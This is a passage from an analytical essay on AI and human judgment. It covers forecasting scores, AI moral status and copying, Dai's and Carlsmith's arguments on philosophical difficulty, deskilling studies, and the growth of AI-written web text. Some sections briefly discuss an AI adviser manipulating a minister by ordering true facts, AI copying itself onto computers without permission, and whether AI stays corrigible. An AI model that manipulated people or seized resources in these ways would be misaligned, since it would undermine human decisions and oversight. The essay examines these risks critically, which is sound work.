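However, gains in checkable skills seem to carry over only partly to judgment. The agents whose reasoning had improved their writing still failed at the same points in the research. If only part of each gain carries over, judgment improves every year but still falls further behind those skills. People might not notice this, because they would compare an AI system's advice with the previous year's advice, not with the growing power of the systems they need advice about.

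### Forecasting as judgment that can be scored

Forecasting is the most promising exception, because predictions about politics or war need judgment and yet events eventually show who was right. Overcoming Bias points out that prediction markets can reward accurate forecasts of rain because courts can enforce bets on it. For training, a developer could use the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. On average, forecasters do best by giving the probability they actually believe, so a model can't improve its expected score by sounding more confident than it should.

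Luck makes the score noisy. Suppose unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22, and it would take about 340 events for this difference to be twice its typical random error. A developer can partly solve this by testing a model on thousands of past events that took place after its training data ends, as long as no later information leaks in. The forecasts can then be scored immediately.

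This works best for questions that resemble many others and have clear outcomes within months or a few years, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June. It helps much less with rare events and with effects that take a generation to appear. A model could become excellent at short-range forecasts without anyone knowing how far to trust its forecasts about the next fifty years.

Forecasts also cover only part of wisdom. A government could use an accurate model to estimate how likely a treaty is to prevent a war, but ministers would still have to decide how much sovereignty to give up in exchange. They would also need one forecast for signing and another for refusing, and if they signed, they could never check whether the forecast for refusing was right.

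## Philosophical questions that AI raises before philosophy can settle them

Philosophers have long argued about which beings have minds, what makes someone the same person over time, and when it is wrong to influence other people. Governments and companies could mostly ignore these arguments because few of their decisions depended on the answers. More decisions depend on the answers now because companies run huge numbers of AI systems that may or may not have interests of their own. Companies can also copy and delete these systems at will, and they sell them to the public as advisers.

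### Whether AI systems have moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a vacuum cleaner wrongs at most its owner. If AI systems can suffer, the companies that run them may be causing suffering on a huge scale, but if they can't, laws to protect them would restrict people without benefiting the systems.

Many philosophers tie moral status to consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a late-2020 survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, about 1,100 of whom answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members.

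| Group | Accept or lean towards "some are conscious" | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3% | 82% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |

The survey took place two years before ChatGPT's release, so its figure for existing systems is a poor guide to what philosophers think of today's models. The split over future systems reflects a disagreement about what consciousness is. A third of the philosophers favoured functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way, so a suitably programmed computer would qualify. Another 13% favoured identity theory, which holds that conscious states are brain states, and 22% favoured dualism, which holds that consciousness is something beyond the physical. On either of those views, a computer might do everything a person does without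 feeling anything.

The computer's behavior won't show which view is right. A language model learns to talk about pain from human writing, and would do so whether or not it felt any. Biologists can look in fish for nerves and brain structures like those involved in human pain, but a chip has neither.

Even agreement about consciousness would not settle what people owe to AI systems. In the same survey, most philosophers thought that some fish are conscious, yet 48% thought it permissible to eat both animals and animal products.

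### Counting beings that people can copy

Law and ethics mostly assume that each individual has one body and one life. A company can run a thousand copies of an AI model, stop them all, restart them from a saved version, or merge what several copies have learned.

Suppose an AI system has moral status, and a company runs 1,000 copies that carry out exactly the same computation. If every copy counts fully, the company could rent more computers until the copies' interests outweighed those of a whole town. If copies could vote, anyone who could afford 51 million of them would decide every election in a country of 50 million voters.

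If identical copies count as one being, then making 999 more copies of a suffering system does no harm, which is hard to believe. The rule also implies that if one of two copies reads a single different word, they become two beings and their combined moral claim on others doubles. Counting copies by how much they differ would avoid this jump, but it would also imply that two people matter less if they are alike, which nobody thinks.

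Suppose a company saves an AI system, runs it in distress for a day, and then restores the saved version, which remembers nothing of that day. The distress still happened, but it is less clear whether anyone died when the company restored the earlier version.

Bourget and Chalmers asked about similar cases involving people. When a teletransporter destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter, 35% said that the person survives and 40% that the person dies. When a digital emulation replaces someone's brain, 28% said that the person survives and 54% that the person dies. If people survive teletransportation and the same holds for software, deleting a system that has a recent backup does it little harm. If they don't, deletion may kill the system even if a perfect copy keeps running. The most popular account of personal identity, with 44%, is that it depends on psychological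 connections such as memory. But two copies can both remember the same past, so this account needs a further rule to determine which is the original, or whether that question has an answer.

### Persuasion by an adviser that can predict the answer

People usually recognise manipulation by its methods, such as lying, hiding facts or playing on fear. An AI adviser might avoid all of these and tell a minister only true and relevant things about a proposed dam, yet be able to predict that she will approve the dam if she hears the benefits first and reject it if she hears the costs first. By picking the order, it would also be picking her decision. Choosing the order at random would leave the decision to chance. The adviser could choose the order that leads to the decision she would reach after long reflection, but then it would have to judge which ways of reflecting are good ones. Human advisers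 also have to choose an order, but they rarely know in advance what decision it will lead to.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes manipulation as his main example in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks that systematic manipulation of people by AI systems could be a permanent catastrophe, and that philosophers poorly understand where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. Advanced AI will also be much better at predicting and steering people than parents are with children or advertisers with customers, so existing customs may give it little guidance.

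Carlsmith explains why an AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people couldn't always rely on asking them what counts as manipulation. The interaction may be too complicated for a person to understand, or there may be no time to ask. The AI may also see that people's answers will depend on how it words the question. It would then have to know what counts as manipulation before it could ask fairly.

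### How quickly philosophers settle questions

David Chalmers, who also helped run the survey, compared philosophy with mathematics and the natural sciences in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He measured progress by how far a field's experts come to agree on true answers to its big questions. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved seven. Philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In an earlier survey of philosophers, from 2009, the leading view had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions.

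Chalmers explains the difference by the fields' starting points. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that almost nobody disputes, and both can reach surprising conclusions from there. Philosophical arguments usually need a further premise that an opponent can easily reject. If someone shows that a theory of consciousness implies that thermostats are slightly conscious, its defenders can simply accept that conclusion. Arguments therefore tend to lead to more sophisticated versions of the old positions. Chalmers thinks this is real progress, since philosophers understand the options better and have ruled out some specific views. But he argues that a community whose experts disagree this much doesn't collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do. A legislature that has to decide on rights for AI systems faces this lack of collective knowledge.

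More research alone may not change this. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have greatly increased their output over the long term without converging on the big questions.

Philosophers' opinions also change slowly. Between 2009 and 2020, in comparable departments, no answer gained more than 6.7 percentage points relative to the average change across all answers to the same question. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts on this measure were under two points. If belief in conscious future AI rose from 39% by 6.7 points every eleven years, it wouldn't reach 80% until the late 2080s. New evidence could speed up this change or reverse it. Both surveys drew mainly on English-speaking philosophers in the analytic tradition, and only 23% of those invited completed the 2020 survey. Philosophers within other traditions might agree more with one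 another, but that wouldn't produce agreement between traditions.

Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, he argues that philosophers have solved many problems, but people don't notice because new problems on the same topic replace them. Many philosophical problems consist of three claims that can't all be true. In Descartes' version of the mind-body problem, the claims are that every truth is or follows from a truth about extension in space, that truths about consciousness are not like this, and that there are truths about consciousness. Descartes rejected the first claim and concluded that the mind is separate from matter. But he assumed that matter is just extension. Scientists and philosophers later came to see matter as something that fills space, so his argument no longer shows that consciousness can't be physical.

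Stoljar's other main example is David Hume's argument that it is never rational to infer the future from the past. Hume assumed that a conclusion is reasonable only if the evidence logically guarantees it. Philosophers now widely reject that assumption, since evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

Stoljar is right that a new question on an old topic doesn't erase the answer to the earlier one. Historians make progress on the causes of a war even though every cause has causes of its own. But his examples suggest that philosophical progress can be too slow for people who must make decisions about AI soon. Hume published his argument in 1739, and Stoljar credits twentieth-century commentators with pointing out the assumption behind it. The solved version of the mind-body problem also isn't the one that matters for AI, because a company can know that Descartes was wrong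 about matter and still not know whether its model can suffer.

### A backlog of decisions

The worry about AI and philosophy can be written as a backlog,

B(t) = B(0) + (a − s)t

where *a* is the number of questions a year that start to need a decision, and *s* is the number that people settle well enough to act on. The backlog grows whenever *a* is greater than *s*. Suppose three such questions arise each decade and people settle one. The backlog then grows by two a decade. If AI makes questions arise ten times as fast and also helps people settle them ten times as fast, the backlog grows by 20 a decade.

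The numbers are invented, and counting questions is somewhat arbitrary, because moral status could count as one question or twenty. People can also remove a question from the backlog without answering it. If governments banned the copying of any system that might be conscious, nobody would need to decide how to count the copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early on institutions for the rights of digital beings, which would give people more time to work on those questions before they become urgent.

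People rarely wait to settle a philosophical question before acting. A company that deletes a model acts as if the model has no claim to continued existence, whether or not anyone there considered the question. The danger is that people answer many of these questions by default and then build industries and laws around the answers.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In 2019, Wei Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on right answers to questions people find very hard. He also listed five ways AI might still turn out well. He originally saw only the first three, and the other two came from other people and made him slightly more optimistic.

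1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They program this into AI, which then solves the problems itself.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or runs simulations of people who work on the problems.
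4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and spends thousands or millions of years on reflection.
5. AI systems remain corrigible, meaning that their users can correct them. Enough users care about philosophy, and the AI keeps them safe until somebody finds the answers.

Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to complete any of these routes without something going wrong. A reader objected that claiming to list the only possible ways out usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai replied that the problem is probably hard if people keep looking for an easy approach and find only hard ones.

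Even if each of the five routes is hard, there could be a good chance that at least one works. If each had a 20% chance and they failed independently, that chance would be about 67%. It would be lower if the routes tended to fail together, as they probably would. A race between companies, for example, would leave less time to solve the problems in advance and also make a worldwide halt less likely.

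Another reader asked whether people need to solve these problems fully, or only well enough for a fairly good future. Dai accepted there is a significant chance that such a future doesn't require much philosophy, but thought it unwise to rely on this.

Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the fifth route. He thought that people who supervise AI and care about philosophy would warn it not to distort their values, and that a corrigible system would take care not to. Dai answered that companies would compete to sell AI that does what its users ask, including users who take risks with their own values. He added that giving the companies control would hand them enormous power, which also corrupts people. Shah agreed that this was a problem, but saw deliberate corruption mainly as a matter of incentives, which policy could address.

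### Whether AI could do the philosophy

One of Shah's replies is that AI may have more room to surpass people in philosophy than in engineering, because animals can manage some technology but no philosophy, and he thought humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy. He also expected AI to end up with roughly the human mix of abilities, because it would develop them much as humans did. AI can also learn from the large body of existing philosophical writing, while much of science depends on slow experiments that yield little data.

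Even if AI could become better at philosophy, developers may not train it to do so. Dai pointed out that there is far more scientific writing than philosophical writing, that companies earn more from technical ability than from philosophical ability, and that experiments keep scientific research from going badly wrong, while philosophy has no similar check. Shah accepted the last point for AI trained directly on each subject. Dai conceded that humans developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, so AI might develop it too. But he asked what people would do if it didn't, and how they would know whether an AI that seemed good at philosophy was helping or misleading them.

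Others are more confident. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI to speed up philosophical progress significantly and compare its possible effect on the field to that of the invention of writing. The pseudonymous author Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the probability at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. One of the essay's better arguments is that evolution never selected people for true philosophical beliefs, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and AI might do the same.

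The essay also describes two ways to train AI philosophers without an answer key. In the first, philosophers grade AI on the quality of its reasoning, and the best AI grades the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write, as most readers of great philosophers seem able to do. But errors could build up. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a successor that was better, the chance of ten correct choices in a row would be about 60%.

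Carl Shulman proposes the other plan. Developers would train several AI systems that reason differently, for example in how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity, and test them on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the system that did best. This would probably weed out careless reasoning, but it would do less to correct mistaken moral starting points, because a system could predict the weather very well without giving any moral weight to animals. Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar doubt, and also admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

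Carlsmith expects AI to become good at philosophy by default, because an AI that is better than people at everything is better at philosophy too. Timing still matters to him, since people may want the help before then. He worries more about disposition, meaning whether AI will use the kind of reasoning that people would endorse. A very capable system could predict exactly how people would extend their idea of honesty to a new case and still act on a different idea.

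This disposition may be unusually hard to train because ethical judgments, unlike forecasts, can never be checked against outcomes. There may also be no objectively right way to extend a moral idea to new cases. If so, AI would have to learn the particular ways people reflect, which vary from person to person. Carlsmith thinks developers could make progress now by collecting examples of people reasoning well about real moral dilemmas and by studying how AI's views change on reflection.

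### How many answers people need soon

Carlsmith also doubts that humanity must solve most of these problems before it builds powerful AI. People make philosophical mistakes all the time about food, honesty and politics. These mistakes often do harm, but most are not permanent. People also don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that AI shouldn't kill people or copy itself onto computers it has no right to use. He argues that people have to take "the next few steps" well without knowing the whole path, as has always been the case. They could first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't seize power, then use it to work on the harder questions.

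This is a good answer to the view that people must settle ethics before they train another model. Carlsmith acknowledges that it works less well for manipulation, because people would be relying on advanced AI to help with the later steps, and that AI would already be able to manipulate them. He also lists exceptions where a wrong answer could become permanent, including early decisions about settling space and governing the world after advanced AI.

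In his exchange with Shah, Dai had already objected to leaving the harder questions until AI can help. Metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, he argued, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI may not be much help with it either. Shah saw no reason why AI would be unable to help merely because people hadn't started. He seems right that a late start alone doesn't make a problem unsolvable. But people who start late will have less basis for judging whether the AI's solution is any good. That matters most for questions like manipulation, which concern the AI's own influence over them.

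Some philosophers propose a way to act under moral uncertainty without settling the questions. People give each moral view a probability and weigh what is at stake if it is true. This works well when a cheap precaution guards against a serious wrong. For example, if a company thinks there is a 1% chance that deleting a model would harm the model, saving a copy may be worth the price of storage.

Harder cases still depend on unsettled philosophical questions. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a model has moral status, and a company runs a million identical copies. The expected number of beings with moral status is 10,000 if the copies count separately and 0.01 if they count as one being. Even if officials gave only a 1% chance to the view that copies count separately, the expected number would be about 100, because the less likely view involves such large numbers that it dominates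 the calculation. Officials could refuse to let small probabilities of huge numbers decide the matter, but they would then need another rule, and choosing one is also a philosophical problem.

Shah hopes that overseers will be cautious, but Dai answers that people may want to avoid risks without knowing how. The same problem arises here. For example, a rule against deleting any system that might be conscious would protect it from a possible wrong, but would also make it harder to delete one that turned out to be dangerous.

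### Problems that leaders don't know they have

Dai has since distinguished between legible and illegible problems, which he also discussed on Forethought's podcast. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it is unsolved, so they are unlikely to deploy AI until somebody solves it. If they overlook or don't understand a problem, it is illegible, and they may deploy AI while it is still unsolved.

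Suppose a company will deploy a powerful system as soon as every problem it knows about looks solved. Researchers will solve the known problems in five years, but an unnoticed one would take ten, so the company deploys five years too early. If extra researchers solve the known problems in three years, it deploys seven years too early. If somebody instead convinces the company that the unnoticed problem is real, it waits until year ten. Dai concludes that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that work on problems everyone can already see may do harm by bringing deployment forward.

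Dai attributes to Christiano the objection that the conclusion is too strong if solving a visible problem is a necessary step towards solving a hidden one. The example also assumes that a company would wait to deploy once it understood the problem. Critics reply that investors and rivals would push it to deploy anyway, and that leaders would ignore even a finished solution if it cost them money. Dai agrees that market pressure is a serious obstacle and thinks overcoming it would take regulation and international agreements, but legislators, like companies, won't act on a problem they can't see.

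The moral status of AI is already fairly easy to recognize as a philosophical problem, since Anthropic discusses it in the document that describes Claude's intended character. Manipulation is easy to recognize when it involves lies, but much harder when an adviser chooses the order of true statements. The questions raised by copying an AI may be the hardest to notice. An engineer who shuts down a thousand copies of a model to free up computers is doing routine maintenance, and nothing in the job would prompt anyone to ask how many beings were involved.

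## What relying on AI does to people's own judgment

Relying on AI could weaken people's own judgment through "cognitive offloading", psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. People have long done this with shopping lists, maps and calculators, but AI can take over much more, including building an argument, finding a bug in a program and deciding what to do next.

Offloading thinking to AI could do harm in several ways. A student who lets AI solve equations may never learn to solve them. A doctor who can already recognise a tumour may get worse at it through lack of practice or attention. People may also misjudge how well they are doing. Getting stuck is usually how they notice that they don't understand something. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove that signal, especially for novices.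 Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a person can fail to learn a new skill without losing an old one, or lose a skill and realise they have lost it.

### Skills that people don't learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on learning with AI, conducted in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics topics. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version instructed to protect learning, and some without AI.

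downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* quotes the main results. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better in practice, and those with the protective version did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards prevented most of this harm. But the students who had them did about as well on the exam as those who had practised alone, so doing more than twice as well in practice had taught them little extra.

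The exam tested what students had just practised, so a lower score means they learned less in those sessions. It doesn't show that AI damaged any ability they already had.

Adults with years of experience can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is only about 15%. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

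The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the library by resolving those errors on their own. Debugging is also the skill people most need if their job is to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

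| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
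| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Some people evidently used AI and still learned. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The participants earned a flat fee for about an hour's work and had no job that depended on knowing Trio.

Other experiments also suggest that AI can teach if the learner still does the work. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group's scores rose by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help, and the gains from the two kinds of help did not differ significantly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged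 students manage their own learning when the AI was not allowed to give answers.

A school can choose such a tutor, but its students can still open an ordinary chatbot at home. Shen and Tamkin found it hard to keep people away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning, but the same may be true of a teenager with homework due in the morning.

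Records of real students cover longer periods than these experiments. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer and later remembered less in supervised tests. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI, so Yao linked its users to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. Neither set of records can prove that AI caused the differences, because students' habits changed in other ways over those years and diligent people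 may use AI more carefully.

### Skills that people lose

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. In those examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

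The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and other things changed too, including their workload. The doctors carried out at least 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, about 74% more than in the first, so they may have been more tired or hurried. They also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, though these were rare enough that a moderate change could have escaped notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

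A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
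| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, but the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning their job, and the average examination in the last phase took place almost a year and a half after the average one in the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm.

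Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once AI is gone, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. The Polish doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched the screen less thoroughly because they were used to a program searching it for them. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

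Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained without it. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

Evidence about thinking in general is weaker. In a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 54 people wrote essays while sensors recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE*, those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote without it. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that the claim about lingering effects depends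 on the last session, which only 18 people took part in. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative reading. One would also expect lower brain activity in anyone using a tool that does part of the task, and it isn't a sign of damage.

In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys can't establish cause. People may reserve AI for tasks that need little thought, and they may misjudge how hard they were thinking.

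### Why short studies could miss a slow decline

Most of the experiments lasted hours or months, which critics of the worry often mention. But if skills fade slowly, short studies would underestimate the loss. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who choose how much hard thinking to hand to AI and how much to practise without it. Using AI only as a tutor or checker doesn't count as handing over. A much simpler equation with the same ingredients is

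dk/dt = δ(1 − a + x − k)

where *k* is unaided skill, *a* is the share of the work a person hands to AI, *x* is extra practice and δ is how quickly skill adjusts. Someone who does everything alone has a *k* of 1. Suppose this person starts handing over 60% of the work and does no extra practice, and that δ is 0.2 a year. Skill then falls by 3% in three months, 11% in a year and 38% in five years. The numbers are invented, but with numbers like these a three-month trial would probably find nothing.

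The decline could also reinforce itself. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility that handing work to AI weakens their ability to do it alone, which makes handing it over more attractive. In the equation, *a* would rise as *k* fell. The students didn't become more careful users with seniority or experience of AI, which counts against the hope that people will grow out of the habit. But the cycle is a conjecture, and nobody has followed the same people for long enough to observe it.

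A longer study wouldn't necessarily find worse effects, because people might learn which tasks they can safely hand over, and teachers might redesign their courses. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is mildly reassuring about use over a term or a year, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no study can yet have followed its users from school into the middle of a career.

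### Overrating work done with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once per question. On average, they got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they had got about 17. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 452 people, which included its own group without AI and paid participants for assessing themselves accurately.

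Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely wrote to ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just copied the question in and accepted the answer with little checking. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own results less accurately, so courses on how AI works may not solve the problem.

It is less clear that AI makes people overrate their own abilities. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they did better than they expected, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI, but the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who used AI recognized that they had learned less, and some said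 they had been lazy. However, Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the Turkish students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

The disagreement may come partly from what people were judging. Fernandes and colleagues asked about answers that people had produced with AI, where a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look right, whereas a person facing a test has some idea of what they know. If that explains the difference, the greater danger is that people trust work done with AI too much, even when they have a fair idea of their own limits. A minister who thinks a briefing is 85% reliable when it is 65% reliable will see less need for a second opinion.

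### Writing, calculators and freed effort

People have feared such effects before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not. The king was probably right that people would memorise less, but writing also let them record laws, compare accounts and build on the work of strangers, which did far more for human judgment than memorising had. Similarly, calculators made long division a rare skill without making engineers worse at designing bridges.

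These cases show that losing a skill can be worthwhile, but they are only a partial guide to AI. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer, and the person using it still has to decide what to calculate. An AI system makes plausible mistakes and can also select the question, so it can replace the judgment that people would need to notice those mistakes. Writing also spread over many centuries, which gave people time to develop schools, archives and habits of criticism.

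How relying on AI affects people's judgment depends on what they do with the effort they save. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Many also said they had learned new skills. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI, and nobody tested what they had learned.

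AI may widen the gap between power and wisdom by helping people do work they can't judge well. A developer who uses AI to build something in an unfamiliar programming language can do more than before, but is poorly equipped to judge whether the result is safe. Choudhuri similarly argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and concludes that developers' judgment has to grow alongside it.

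### From individual skill to collective wisdom

People who supervise AI need enough skill to catch its mistakes. If an AI makes errors in 10% of cases and a human checker catches 80% of them, errors go uncaught in 2% of cases. If the checker's skill declines until they catch only half, that share rises to 5%. But if the AI's error rate meanwhile falls to 4%, the share is 2% again. So AI could improve quickly enough to make up for its supervisors' loss of skill.

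Somebody has to check whether the AI's error rate has fallen, and that takes the same skill that people are losing. A company might see fewer reported errors because its AI has improved or because its employees have stopped noticing mistakes.

Groups can lose understanding even if their members remain competent. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes work by Margaret-Anne Storey, who uses the term "cognitive debt" for the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own software. Each programmer might be able to explain any page of the code without anyone knowing why the parts fit together as they do. A ministry that let AI draft most of its rules could lose its shared understanding of them in the same way.

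People who rely heavily on the same AI system could also end up making the same mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all instead follow one AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. The actual loss would be smaller, because real voters share newspapers and parties and so were never independent. It would also be smaller if people used several AI systems or still challenged the advice.

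On the other hand, a society doesn't need everyone to have every skill. Most people can't judge whether a bridge is safe, and they do well enough by relying on the few who can. Offloading judgment to AI would threaten this mainly if experts did it too, or if other people could no longer tell which experts to trust. The experiments on learning are worrying because today's novices will be the experts of the 2040s. A hospital or software company could rely on its senior staff for twenty years before anyone found that the juniors had never learned to replace them.

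There is very little direct evidence that relying on AI weakens political or moral judgment. The experiments measured performance on mathematics exams, programming quizzes, logic questions and polyp detection. None measured whether a committee, an electorate or a government made worse decisions after its members began to rely on AI. Someone who stops practising algebra may still be just as good at judging a candidate for office. But political and moral judgment might suffer more than these skills do, because voters who choose badly seldom get clear feedback.

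Where a skill is well defined, employers can require people to practise it. Airlines have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and a hospital could set aside days without AI. Practice may have to be more deliberate than simply working without AI, because the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without it when their detection rate fell. The equivalent for a voter or a minister is harder to identify, since there is no agreement on which exercises maintain political judgment.

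## What AI does to public information and argument

People with good judgment can still decide badly if the information they share is bad. Epistemic pollution is the spread of false, manipulative or low-quality content that makes it harder to find out what is true. As with factory smoke, whoever releases the content may profit while most of the harm falls on everyone else. AI could add to this pollution by making such content cheap to produce, arguing well for false claims, flattering its users, and giving millions of people much the same answer. Several experiments suggest that AI could also help reduce it.

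### AI-written text on the web

Filling a thousand web pages once required paying writers, but a language model can now do it for a few dollars. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, captured between January 2019 and August 2026. By the end of that period, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

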